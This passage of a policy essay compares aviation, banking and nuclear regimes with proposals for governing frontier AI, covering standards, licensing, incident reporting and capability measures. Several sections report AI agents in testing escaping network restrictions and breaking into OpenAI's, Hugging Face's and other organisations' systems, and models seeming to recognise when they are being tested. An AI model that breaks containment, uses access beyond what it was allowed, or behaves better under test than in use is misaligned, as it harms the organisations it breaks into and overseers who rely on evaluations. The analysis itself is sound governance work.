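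OpenAI's plan would build on the national institutes of ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would run the work with national industry bodies. The standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", according to text quoted in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026). Each government would decide whether to put them into law. OpenAI cited aviation and financial stability as fields where countries share technical standards and keep their own authority.

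The plan focuses on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of developing their successors. The standards could cover how to measure this, when a person must review automated research, and how to classify and report incidents. If a model disabled a safeguard in a Tokyo laboratory, for example, Japanese and British officials would rate the incident on the same severity scale.

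OpenAI's comparison with aviation is only partly right, because a country that departs from an ICAO standard has to notify other countries, and they can refuse entry to its aircraft. A standard that governments can ignore without telling anyone is closer to the IAEA's advice on reactor safety.

OpenAI would benefit from standards that can't block its products, but it has also asked for binding rules at home. Twelve days earlier, Lehane (2026) had called on the company's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, the company wanted Congress to require testing, independent assessment, incident reports and evaluations before a model's release. OpenAI therefore seems to want roughly the division of labour in banking, where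 international standards have no legal force and national rules are binding.

On the same day as OpenAI's plan, Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish president Alexander Stubb published a call that asked for more. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. They want mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators given enough access to judge the risks. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

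The Støre–Stubb call does not mention penalties. Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories, and because most frontier developers are based in those two countries, the institution would have little to verify without them. Five of the ten countries in OpenAI's plan did sign, including Germany and Canada.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has also proposed a body for "technology stability". The phrase recalls the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018 and which relies on persuasion.

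In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly with headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials have put much of the emphasis on sharing AI with developing countries, which makes the proposal closer to Ho and colleagues' access body than to their standard-setter. The organisation could compete for members with one led by the United States.

On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States and China did not sign the call either. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked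 countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

The table compares the proposals that say most about how the work would be divided.

| Proposal | Regime it copies | Who writes standards | Who audits or verifies | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Aviation, shipping, money laundering | IAIO, with regulators and companies | IAIO certifies countries | National regulators; other countries restrict trade |
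| Ho and colleagues | Aviation, nuclear, money laundering | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Possibly the same body | Left open |
| Belfield | Nuclear | International AI Agency | The same agency | National regulators; chip exporters cut off supplies |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Aviation, financial stability | National institutes and industry bodies, led by the US | Common measurements and incident reports | National governments, if they choose |
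| Støre–Stubb call | None named | Possible new institution | The institution would "enable verification" | Not specified |

### Private standards

AI companies are also planning a standards authority modelled on FINRA, a private body that writes rules for American brokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them. Brokers take these penalties seriously because most of them can't deal with the public unless they belong to FINRA, and a federal agency oversees its work.

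Another private effort, the Appia Foundation, would help outsiders check whether companies meet existing standards. OpenAI helped found it and describes it in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. Appia would turn broad international standards into specific criteria, so that assessors in different countries look for the same things. OpenAI hopes national institutions will then accept one another's evidence. This would be an early form of mutual recognition, covering test results but not yet licences.

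### What governments can enforce today

The EU has the most complete law. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, and developers of those that pose "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply, and it calls for technical documentation that EU officials can review, according to CIO Dive.

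Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. The law applies to American and Chinese companies that sell there but, like the EU's ban on individual airlines, it puts no direct pressure on their home governments.

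In the United States, some states have acted before Congress. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York has passed the RAISE Act, and Illinois has advanced a similar measure, SB 315. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) urges the federal government to build on all three. But OpenAI's plan would stop states from adding their own rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. That would be simpler for companies, but if Congress passed weaker rules, the country would lose its only general safety laws for frontier AI.

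China requires companies to pass a security assessment and register with regulators before offering many generative AI services to the public. This is a form of licensing, although much of it concerns what the services are allowed to say.

The strongest action against a frontier model so far came from the US government, which has no licensing law for AI. In late May 2026, President Trump dropped an order on voluntary review of new models on the day he was due to sign it. He signed a different version in early June. It called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

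On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, including Fable. Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. Later in June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small set of companies at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

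The June withdrawal shows that a government can take a leading model off the market quickly without an international agreement. But there was no published standard, and according to *What Should Be Done*, a commentary written that month, not even the administration seemed to know what a company had to do to get approval. An airline that loses its operating certificate, by contrast, can look up the rule it broke. A foreign government can't judge whether the American review is strict, lax or political without knowing the test.

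Governments launched the international network of national institutes in 2024 to compare testing methods and share research. The network can't order companies to delay a release. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute have tested OpenAI's models, and OpenAI says their work led to concrete improvements in its systems, but most of this testing depends on companies' cooperation.

### The jobs nobody does

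Of the seven regulatory functions, national or regional authorities already perform several for frontier AI, at least in part.

| Function | Who performs it in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Writing the standard | Only general standards exist internationally, such as ISO 42001 on managing AI; none sets agreed safety limits for frontier models |
| Making it national law | The EU, China and some US states, each with its own rules |
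| Licensing | China for many public services; the US through an informal review |
| Inspecting | National institutes, mostly by agreement; the European Commission can require access |
| Sanctioning firms | The European Commission, Chinese regulators and California; the US government through export controls |
| Auditing the national regulator | Nobody |
| Responding to emergencies | National authorities, with no international body in charge of coordination |

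Auditing the national regulator, the IAIO's main purpose, is the only function that nobody performs at all. An auditor would need an agreed standard, which helps explain why most of the 2026 proposals start with standards. The institutes could begin more modestly, for example by visiting one another to check whether each has enough qualified staff and access to models. At present, a Kenyan official who relies on CAISI's tests of an American model has nothing like an ICAO audit score to show whether CAISI does its job well.

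## Which features would transfer to frontier AI?

AI governance could borrow more from the older regimes than audits of national regulators. Governments could also make access to their markets depend on how well a developer's home country supervises it, supervise the biggest developers jointly, require reports of serious incidents, and have experts review one another's work. Each feature depended on particular conditions in its original field. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions better than aviation or banking did, but the lack of a strong American regulator is a problem for nearly all the features.

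### Certifying states instead of companies

ICAO audits governments because countries have to rely on foreign inspectors they can't supervise. Countries that use foreign AI models are clearly in a similar position. A Kenyan hospital that uses an American model can't check how the developer trained it, and the Kenyan government would find checking almost as hard.

Certifying a regulator may suit AI better than certifying a model. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that people disagree more about what to measure in an AI model than about what makes an aircraft airworthy, and that models change quickly. An auditor of a regulator can avoid much of this problem by asking whether the regulator can demand access to an unreleased model, how many of its staff could find a hidden flaw, and what happened the last time it objected to a release. These questions should still apply when new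 models come out.

Someone would have to write a standard for regulators, train auditors and decide who judges the results. Few countries have companies that train frontier models, so the first round of audits could be much smaller than ICAO's. Trager and colleagues want auditors to check a regulator's effectiveness as well as its laws, as FATF does when it assesses countries on 11 outcomes related to money laundering. This is wise because ICAO's auditors keep finding countries with good aviation laws but weak enforcement.

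Audits would be difficult to introduce because the first two countries to audit would be the United States and China. Each might use the audits to learn about the other's companies, as Trager and colleagues warn, and either could withdraw rather than fail. But an AI auditor could start by publishing scores, and issue certificates only once governments trust it. Canada has stayed in ICAO's programme despite a falling score, probably in part because a low score doesn't automatically close any markets. Starting with scores would make the proposal much weaker, but the two countries that matter most would be more likely to take part.

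### Market access that depends on home oversight

The FAA's ratings work when a foreign airline needs American routes more than American passengers need that airline. They also rely on a standard that the other country has accepted. For AI, the first condition holds for only some countries, and no such standard exists yet.

Suppose an Indian company trains a frontier model, runs it in a data centre near Mumbai and sells access over the internet to a bank in Paris. Nothing passes through customs, but the bank signs a contract and pays invoices. The EU's AI Act already applies to the developer. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026.

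To require oversight by a developer's home regulator as well, the EU would need an extra rule like the FAA's. European officials would visit the Indian regulator and check whether it can inspect developers and stop a release. If it couldn't, the company could keep selling its current model in Europe but could not launch a new one there until India fixed the problem. A bank that bought the new model anyway would face a fine. The United States could adopt the same rule, with the Commerce Department making the visits, and could also withhold advanced chips, the incentive that Belfield relies on.

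Such a freeze would make more sense for AI than it does for aviation, where an airline's extra flights are about as safe as its existing ones. A new model can do things the old one couldn't, so it carries most of the unknown risk. The freeze would also hurt an AI developer more than it hurts an airline, because a competitive model may have few buyers within a year.

Enforcement would miss some use. A student in Lyon could disguise her location, and if the company published the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), anyone with enough chips could run a copy. But businesses that spend heavily on AI are easier to find than individual users. Trager and colleagues also cite a study which found that international treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims.

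The threat of a ban is weakest against the United States. Suppose, using invented figures, that European firms gain €60 billion a year from American models and would gain €40 billion from the best alternatives, so a ban on American models would cost Europe €20 billion a year. If American developers earn €15 billion a year in Europe, the ban hurts Europe more than it hurts them. In the same example, losing the Indian model might cost Europe only €1 billion, because customers could switch to an American one. The United States can also threaten to cut off its customers' access. Researchers at the Oxford Martin School have told British MPs that the UK can't rely on continued access to the most advanced AI.

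The EU could still act against one American developer at a time. If it withdrew a single model, European customers could switch to another American one, perhaps at a cost of €2 billion, while the developer might lose €5 billion in sales to its rivals, which makes the threat much easier to believe. In September 2026 a Commission spokesman publicly raised the possibility of recalling models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. But the threat puts pressure on the company, which may not pass it on to Washington. The EU also needs people who can judge the models, and its evaluation unit has 36, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

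### Supervising a few large developers together

Supervisory colleges suit industries in which a few large groups operate in many countries, and frontier AI fits that description at least as well as banking does. Suppose India's institute finds that a model refuses to help design a virus when asked in English but agrees when asked in Bengali. The developer tells Indian officials that it has fixed the fault, but tells Japanese officials that a fix is due in January. At a college meeting, the officials would quickly discover that the two accounts conflict.

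A supervisory college also needs a home supervisor that can examine the whole firm. BCCI's supervisors pooled what they knew, without much success. CAISI tests American models mostly by agreement with their developers, so it might know only what a company chose to show it.

Some Americans have proposed ways to fill this gap. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a regulator modelled on the FAA, with compulsory technical tests. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that two senators, Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, introduced a bill in September 2026 to create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At the maximum rate, a year-long violation would cost about $91 million. A company with billions in revenue could treat that as a business expense, so the board's other powers would matter more than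 the fine.

Host countries would need some power as well. Britain protected British depositors by making Silicon Valley Bank set up a local subsidiary. The nearest equivalent for AI might be to make a developer run its model in a local data centre, with local staff who can shut the model down. That would help if the model misbehaved there, but each extra copy would increase the risk of theft.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Anthropic cites bank supervision as a model. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that the plan leaves out what makes bank supervision work. A bank doesn't decide whether its supervisor gets paid, and the supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order. The paper proposes paying evaluators from a fund that all the developers contribute to, and giving them a contractual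 right to halt certain steps, such as releasing a model above a set capability level.

A company might let the contract lapse once an evaluator says no. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that American bank supervision also began by agreement, when New York's clearing house examined its members and expelled those that failed. The comparison is limited because a bank needed the clearing house to do business, whereas a developer that left an evaluation scheme would lose little unless customers, insurers or governments insisted on membership. A contract could therefore help supervisors gain experience, but it can't replace a law for long.

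### Reporting serious incidents

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing bypassed network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

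OpenAI's disclosure was still useful. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. If OpenAI had reported in May, Anthropic might have started looking two months earlier.

A deadline alone would not have ensured early notice. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of understanding what had happened, it could have met the deadline in July, just as a health ministry can notify WHO on time weeks after an outbreak begins. The rule should require a short notice within a few days of any unexplained breach of containment, and a fuller report later.

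The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that tight deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to know the cause already. The concern is fair, but reporting in two stages mostly addresses it. Under a draft scheme called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), for example, members would have four business days to report an incident and 30 days to publish a preliminary report, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

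The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), written by staff of Cisco, NVIDIA and Hugging Face, among others, cites NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation as an example. CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, by the pilot and former UN official Gabriel Accascina, explains why pilots trust that system. Accascina once strayed into restricted airspace after another radio call drowned out part of his instructions. He reported it to NASA, which can't punish pilots. NASA kept his name confidential, and reporting promptly gave him limited immunity for an inadvertent violation.

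SAFE has no public body like NASA at its centre, and governments would only be observers. It could also copy aviation's practice of having one body regulate airlines and another investigate accidents. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that without this separation, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

A reader replied to Accascina that lawmakers would be reluctant to offer AI companies immunity after so many containment failures. Lawmakers would be right to refuse blanket immunity, which aviation doesn't offer either. A government could waive the fine for an honest mistake that a developer reports on time, while still making the developer repair the damage and letting victims sue. It should penalize developers far more heavily for hiding an incident than for the incident itself.

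The same reader pointed out that controllers can see an aircraft on radar, whereas nobody outside an AI company can see its tests. Regulators will therefore need reports from other people as well as from the company itself. Hugging Face, as a victim, could have reported the break-in, and the EU has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

A proposal in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* would require companies to report events such as deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure, but would make reporting near misses voluntary. Voluntary reporting is sensible for most near misses, since thousands of trivial reports would make the important ones hard to find. But an agent that escapes and harms nobody could count as a near miss, and companies should have to report escapes because other developers need to hear about them quickly.

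Governments that report incidents also need protection. If Japan reports that a model has escaped from a Tokyo laboratory and other countries respond by blocking every Japanese model, the next government will be tempted to delay its report. An agreement could limit restrictions to the model involved unless a country publishes evidence for broader ones. The health regulations have a similar rule, but countries still suspended flights from South Africa after it reported Omicron, so an AI version would need some penalty for breaking it.

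Each country would also need an office to receive the reports, one that other countries can reach at any hour. An organisation would have to pass warnings between these offices, as the IAEA's emergency centre does for nuclear accidents. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) concludes that the capacity to respond to AI incidents exists only on paper.

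### Reviews by peers

National AI institutes could begin reviewing one another with very few new arrangements, because they already compare testing methods and employ the people who would do the reviewing. British experts might spend two weeks in Tokyo, repeat one of the Japanese institute's tests and see whether they get the same result. The reviewers could also use reports that companies already write under a voluntary framework for the G7's code of conduct. The OECD launched that framework in February 2025, according to Brookings.

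Institutes might want more than advice in return for being open with one another. Trager and colleagues describe how the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, has testing bodies review one another and forbids countries to repeat the tests those bodies have done. A similar arrangement for AI would give developers a reason to support the reviews, because they wouldn't have to take the same test in ten countries. But if one institute was too lenient, its mistake would affect all ten.

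Confidential review among developers would be harder to transfer. INPO, the American nuclear operators' group, could rely on its members' shared fate, a common insurer and a strong regulator. Of these three, AI developers have the shared fate, because a disaster caused by one company's model would probably bring tough rules for all of them.

Simpson and colleagues studied how far this experience applies to AI. They draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, then make five recommendations to industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum and two to national regulators. They think such groups can apply developers' expertise to new risks without overburdening companies. Addressing regulators as well makes sense, since INPO's peer pressure alone had not fixed the Peach Bottom plant.

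In March 2025 the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to share information about flaws in their models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities. Members may use what they learn only for safety and security. The forum says the agreement led to concrete improvements in its first year, but gives few details. The agreement covers only what members choose to share, whereas INPO's inspectors examine nuclear plants in person.

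Nuclear operators had less to lose from inspections than AI companies do. Most American power companies in 1979 had a local monopoly, so they wouldn't lose customers by showing a visitor the control room. An AI company that shows its training methods to a rival could lose its lead. Reviewers could avoid training methods and examine areas such as how a company isolates its test systems, protects its weights and handles warnings from staff. The summer's failures also occurred in these areas.

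Promises that no regulator enforces have a mixed record. Companies that signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024 had until February 2025 to publish their plans for severe risks. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites a tracker in which six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

### How much would governments have to build?

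The table ranks the five features from the least new institution to the most.

| Rank | Feature | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Peer review | National institutes, their network and the Frontier Model Forum | Regular visits and rules on confidentiality |
| 2 | Incident reporting | Legal duties in the EU and California; the SAFE draft | A common definition, contact points, a neutral office and investigators |
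| 3 | Colleges of supervisors | National institutes and the EU's AI Office | An American supervisor with legal powers |
| 4 | Market access | EU powers over companies; US export controls | An agreed standard and teams to assess foreign regulators |
| 5 | Certifying states | Nothing comparable for AI | A standard, an international body and its auditors |

Third and fourth place are close. One government could set up a market-access rule alone, whereas a supervisory college needs several, but without an agreed standard the rule would look like ordinary protectionism. The ranking is also a poor guide to how useful each feature would be, since peer review is easy to set up partly because nobody has to obey the reviewers.

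### A few countries first, or everyone?

The Basel Committee began as a small club whose rules spread later, whereas ICAO aimed for nearly universal membership from the start.

The production of frontier AI looks more like banking. A few countries have the leading developers, the chip industry and most of the experts, so a small group could agree on rules for much of the industry. A small group could also update rules faster. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that the main worldwide standards bodies typically revise a standard every five years. It rates a group of 11 mostly rich signatories of a 2024 declaration high on responsiveness and expertise but low on legitimacy, and gives a worldwide group the opposite ratings.

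The harm from AI looks more like an epidemic. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a criminal with a stolen copy could operate from almost anywhere. Countries without a frontier developer also have little reason to follow rules they had no part in writing. Accascina cites ICANN, the private organisation that manages internet names, as a warning: it took from 1998 to 2016 to gain legitimacy that matched its work, and he says including other countries early would have been easier.

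*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) favours the Basel approach, with baseline standards, a public record of each country's progress, and export controls to discourage countries from staying out. Trager and colleagues add that a club that starts without some countries gives them a reason to negotiate. But Basel's founders included the countries whose banks most needed supervising, and an AI club without the United States or China would lack that advantage.

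Universal membership wouldn't solve that problem, because a great power can block enforcement or leave an agreement of any size. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, notes that Russia protected Syria in the UN Security Council after Syria broke the ban on chemical weapons, and that the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018.

The best order probably differs by feature. Peer review, colleges and market-access rules can start with the countries that have capable institutes, as long as others can join on published terms. Certification can follow once there is a standard to certify against. Incident reporting should be open to every country from the start, because a warning is most useful to a government that couldn't have spotted the danger itself. It may also be the easiest feature to agree on with China. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International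 Standards* suggests incident response plans as a suitable topic for a group that includes China and the United States. The Soviet Union and the United States joined the nuclear notification treaty during the Cold War.

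## Which features would not transfer to frontier AI?

Even if China and the United States joined the same agreement, it would lack several conditions that the older regimes depend on. Bank supervisors agree on how to measure a bank's strength. ICAO can take two years over a standard because aircraft change slowly. Airliners have to land somewhere, engineers learn from crashes what to fix, and countries lose money when they shut out one another's airlines and banks. Frontier AI meets each of these conditions poorly or not at all, although there is a reasonable counterargument in each case.

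### No equivalent of the capital ratio

A bank's capital ratio shows roughly how much the bank can lose before its depositors lose money. Laws on frontier AI mostly rely on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, with thresholds of 10²⁵ in the EU and 10²⁶ in California's SB 53 as passed in 2025. That is more like measuring a bank's total assets. A high count suggests that a model may be powerful, but doesn't show what protects people if something goes wrong.

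The count of training operations is also becoming a worse guide to how powerful a model is. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. California's threshold would miss those models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶, and at that level it would miss them too.

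In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user backslashN called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying computing power. In reply, a commenter pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10²⁶.

According to Ansari, outside auditors check banks' figures, whereas AI regulators rely on what developers report about themselves. Chips that reliably count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use.

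Capability tests come closer to measuring danger, because they show whether a model can, for example, break into a computer network. But OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report on its November 2026 model, found more signs that the model recognised when it was being tested. A model that behaves better in tests than in use could pass when it should fail. The quality of a bank's loans, by contrast, doesn't depend on whether an examiner is present.

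OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed another measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before the later training that turns it into a useful assistant. Developers would agree on limits and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. OpenAI published its own figures for 13 models, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years.

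Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that companies' scores on this measure aren't directly comparable, because companies split text into different units and test on different data. The measure also doesn't reflect later training. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Developers could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support a limit as one measure among several, but point out that a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable and still look weak, because it would predict ordinary text badly.

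The best reply is that the capital ratio was crude when supervisors agreed on it in 1988, and they later added a leverage ratio and a liquidity rule. Kaplan proposes a similar mixture of measures for AI, combining a finished model's capabilities, its ability to escape monitoring and the share of AI research that AI does.

That approach seems right, but economists could test bank capital against 150 years of crises, and AI has no such record. AI companies also keep much of the relevant evidence secret, whereas a bank can't withhold its capital ratio. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

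### How far AI moves in one rule cycle

METR measures progress by a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the best public models at up to 27 hours. An ICAO standard takes about 24 months to reach a vote:

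doublings = 24 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 6.7

growth = 2^6.7 ≈ 100 times

The table does the same sum for other rules in aviation, banking, nuclear power and health.

| Rule | Time taken | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear notification treaty, from accident to adoption | 5 months | 1.4 | 2.6 times |
| Health regulations, from complete draft to adoption | 16 months | 4.4 | 22 times |
| ICAO standard, from proposal to vote | 2 years | 6.7 | 100 times |
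| Basel II, from start to publication | almost 6 years | almost 20 | several hundred thousand times |

The last row is a good reason not to take the extrapolation literally. Even the third row would mean tasks of 2,700 hours, about 16 months of full-time work, and nobody knows whether the trend will last that long.

But two years is too slow for any rule that names a particular test or score. Suppose an AI counterpart to ICAO proposed a test made of 50-hour tasks, which today's best public models would usually fail. At the current pace, models would be able to complete half of them in a little over three months, about 21 months before the vote. If the doubling time lengthened to six months, models would reach that point in about five months, still about 19 months before the vote.

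That doesn't mean models will be 100 times as useful or as dangerous. The time horizon is measured mainly on software tasks with checkable answers, and a model that succeeds half the time is of limited use where mistakes have serious consequences. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Regulators therefore can't yet keep up by having AI write new tests.

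Progress could also be faster than the table assumes. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, in its assessment of Anthropic, put the recent rate of progress at roughly twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

One way to cope is to separate principles from technical details. An international standard could require developers to be able to detect and stop a model that leaves its test environment, which should make sense for any model. An annex would list the tests and scores, and a technical panel could revise it every three months. Each change would take effect unless a majority of countries objected.

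Aviation already has something like this fast channel. International aviation standards take years, but the FAA sent pilots emergency instructions nine days after the first 737 MAX crash. It could do so because it has the power to give orders, and governments may not want to give an international panel that power. Governments could also agree to a principle because it is vague. The Vienna Declaration's promises about old reactors are so loose that it is hard to catch anyone breaking them.

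### Harm before there is anything to sell

Market access gives a government leverage over a company that wants to sell a product, but an AI model can do damage before it goes on sale. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, its second pause in two months, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the security upgrades OpenAI had made after the attack on Hugging Face were not enough.

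A prototype airliner also flies before anyone certifies it, but it mainly endangers its crew and the people underneath. An AI agent being tested in California can break into a company in France. Even California's own AI safety law, SB 53, didn't cover the Hugging Face attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

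Openly released models are harder to withdraw than aircraft. When the FAA grounded the MAX, airlines parked their planes. If the European Commission orders a model off the market, the developer can switch off its own servers, but thousands of people may already have downloaded the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes free tools that run smaller models on ordinary computers, and cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes.

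Governments could deal with the first problem by licensing developers instead of products, as nuclear regulators do when they license a power station and its operator before any fuel arrives. An AI licence could cover research and internal use as well as sales. It might require a developer to isolate its test systems, report escapes and be able to stop a run quickly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate safeguards for each of these stages, including a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

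Inspectors would need to examine more than written policies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI's actions, and how the company divides its computing power. None of these measurements depends on the company having a product for sale.

The US government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. These are sensible subjects for a licence, but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. A company that breaks a voluntary commitment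 also keeps its right to operate.

Licensing wouldn't recall weights that are already public. It could require approval before a developer releases new ones, although Gomes warns that restrictions without a supervised alternative may send users to providers with less oversight. He wants safeguards built into the chips instead, but this would be delayed by the long development times that Ansari describes.

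### Could a developer move away?

If one country requires AI developers to be licensed, they might threaten to leave. How credible that threat is depends on what they would have to move.

| | What moves easily | What is hard to move or escape |
|---|---|---|
| Ship | Its registration, while the ship keeps trading | Inspections in the ports it uses |
| Aircraft | Its registration, if the old registry agrees | Foreign airports, and owners who can seize it |
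| Bank | Money | Head office, depositors and access to financial centres |
| AI developer | Copies of its models | Data centres, power supply, specialist staff and customers |

A shipowner can change flags without changing anything else, so ships are the easiest of the four to relocate. A frontier developer is more like a bank. It could send a copy of its model abroad in hours, but it would also need somewhere with enough computing power to train the next one. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries.

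Smaller training runs are easier to move to another country. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 32,000 of these chips 90 days. If better methods cut the run to 10²⁵ operations, about 3,200 chips would be enough, and many more countries could host it. The United States can still refuse to export the chips, but that doesn't affect chips already abroad.

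Developers would probably choose a rich country with cheap power and good courts. The banks that Houston and colleagues studied also favored countries with good courts. A developer could keep its head office and staff in San Francisco and run its riskiest experiments through a foreign subsidiary, much as some banks lend more recklessly abroad. The home regulator would then have to supervise the whole group, as bank supervisors learned to do after Banco Ambrosiano collapsed.

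A company that moves abroad must still follow the rules of the countries where it sells. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies to developers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based. Threats to leave Europe are therefore weaker than they sound, unless the company is willing to give up its European customers. The threat is more credible against a small country with strict rules on research and few buyers.

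### When the first accident is the big one

ICAO's rates for 2025 imply roughly 80 accidents to large aircraft, four of which killed anyone. Investigators could interview most of the crews and examine the aircraft. Engineers learn a lot even from a fatal crash, and the manufacturer can then fix the thousands of similar planes still flying. Learning from a steady supply of limited accidents is one reason flying became so safe.

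AI may not produce small accidents that regulators can learn from before a large one happens. In nuclear power, Chernobyl and Fukushima cost far more than all the smaller accidents combined, so a regulator that had studied only the smaller ones would have badly underestimated the danger. If an AI system helped someone cause a pandemic, there might be no earlier accident of the same kind to learn from, and the world might not recover in time to apply what it learned.

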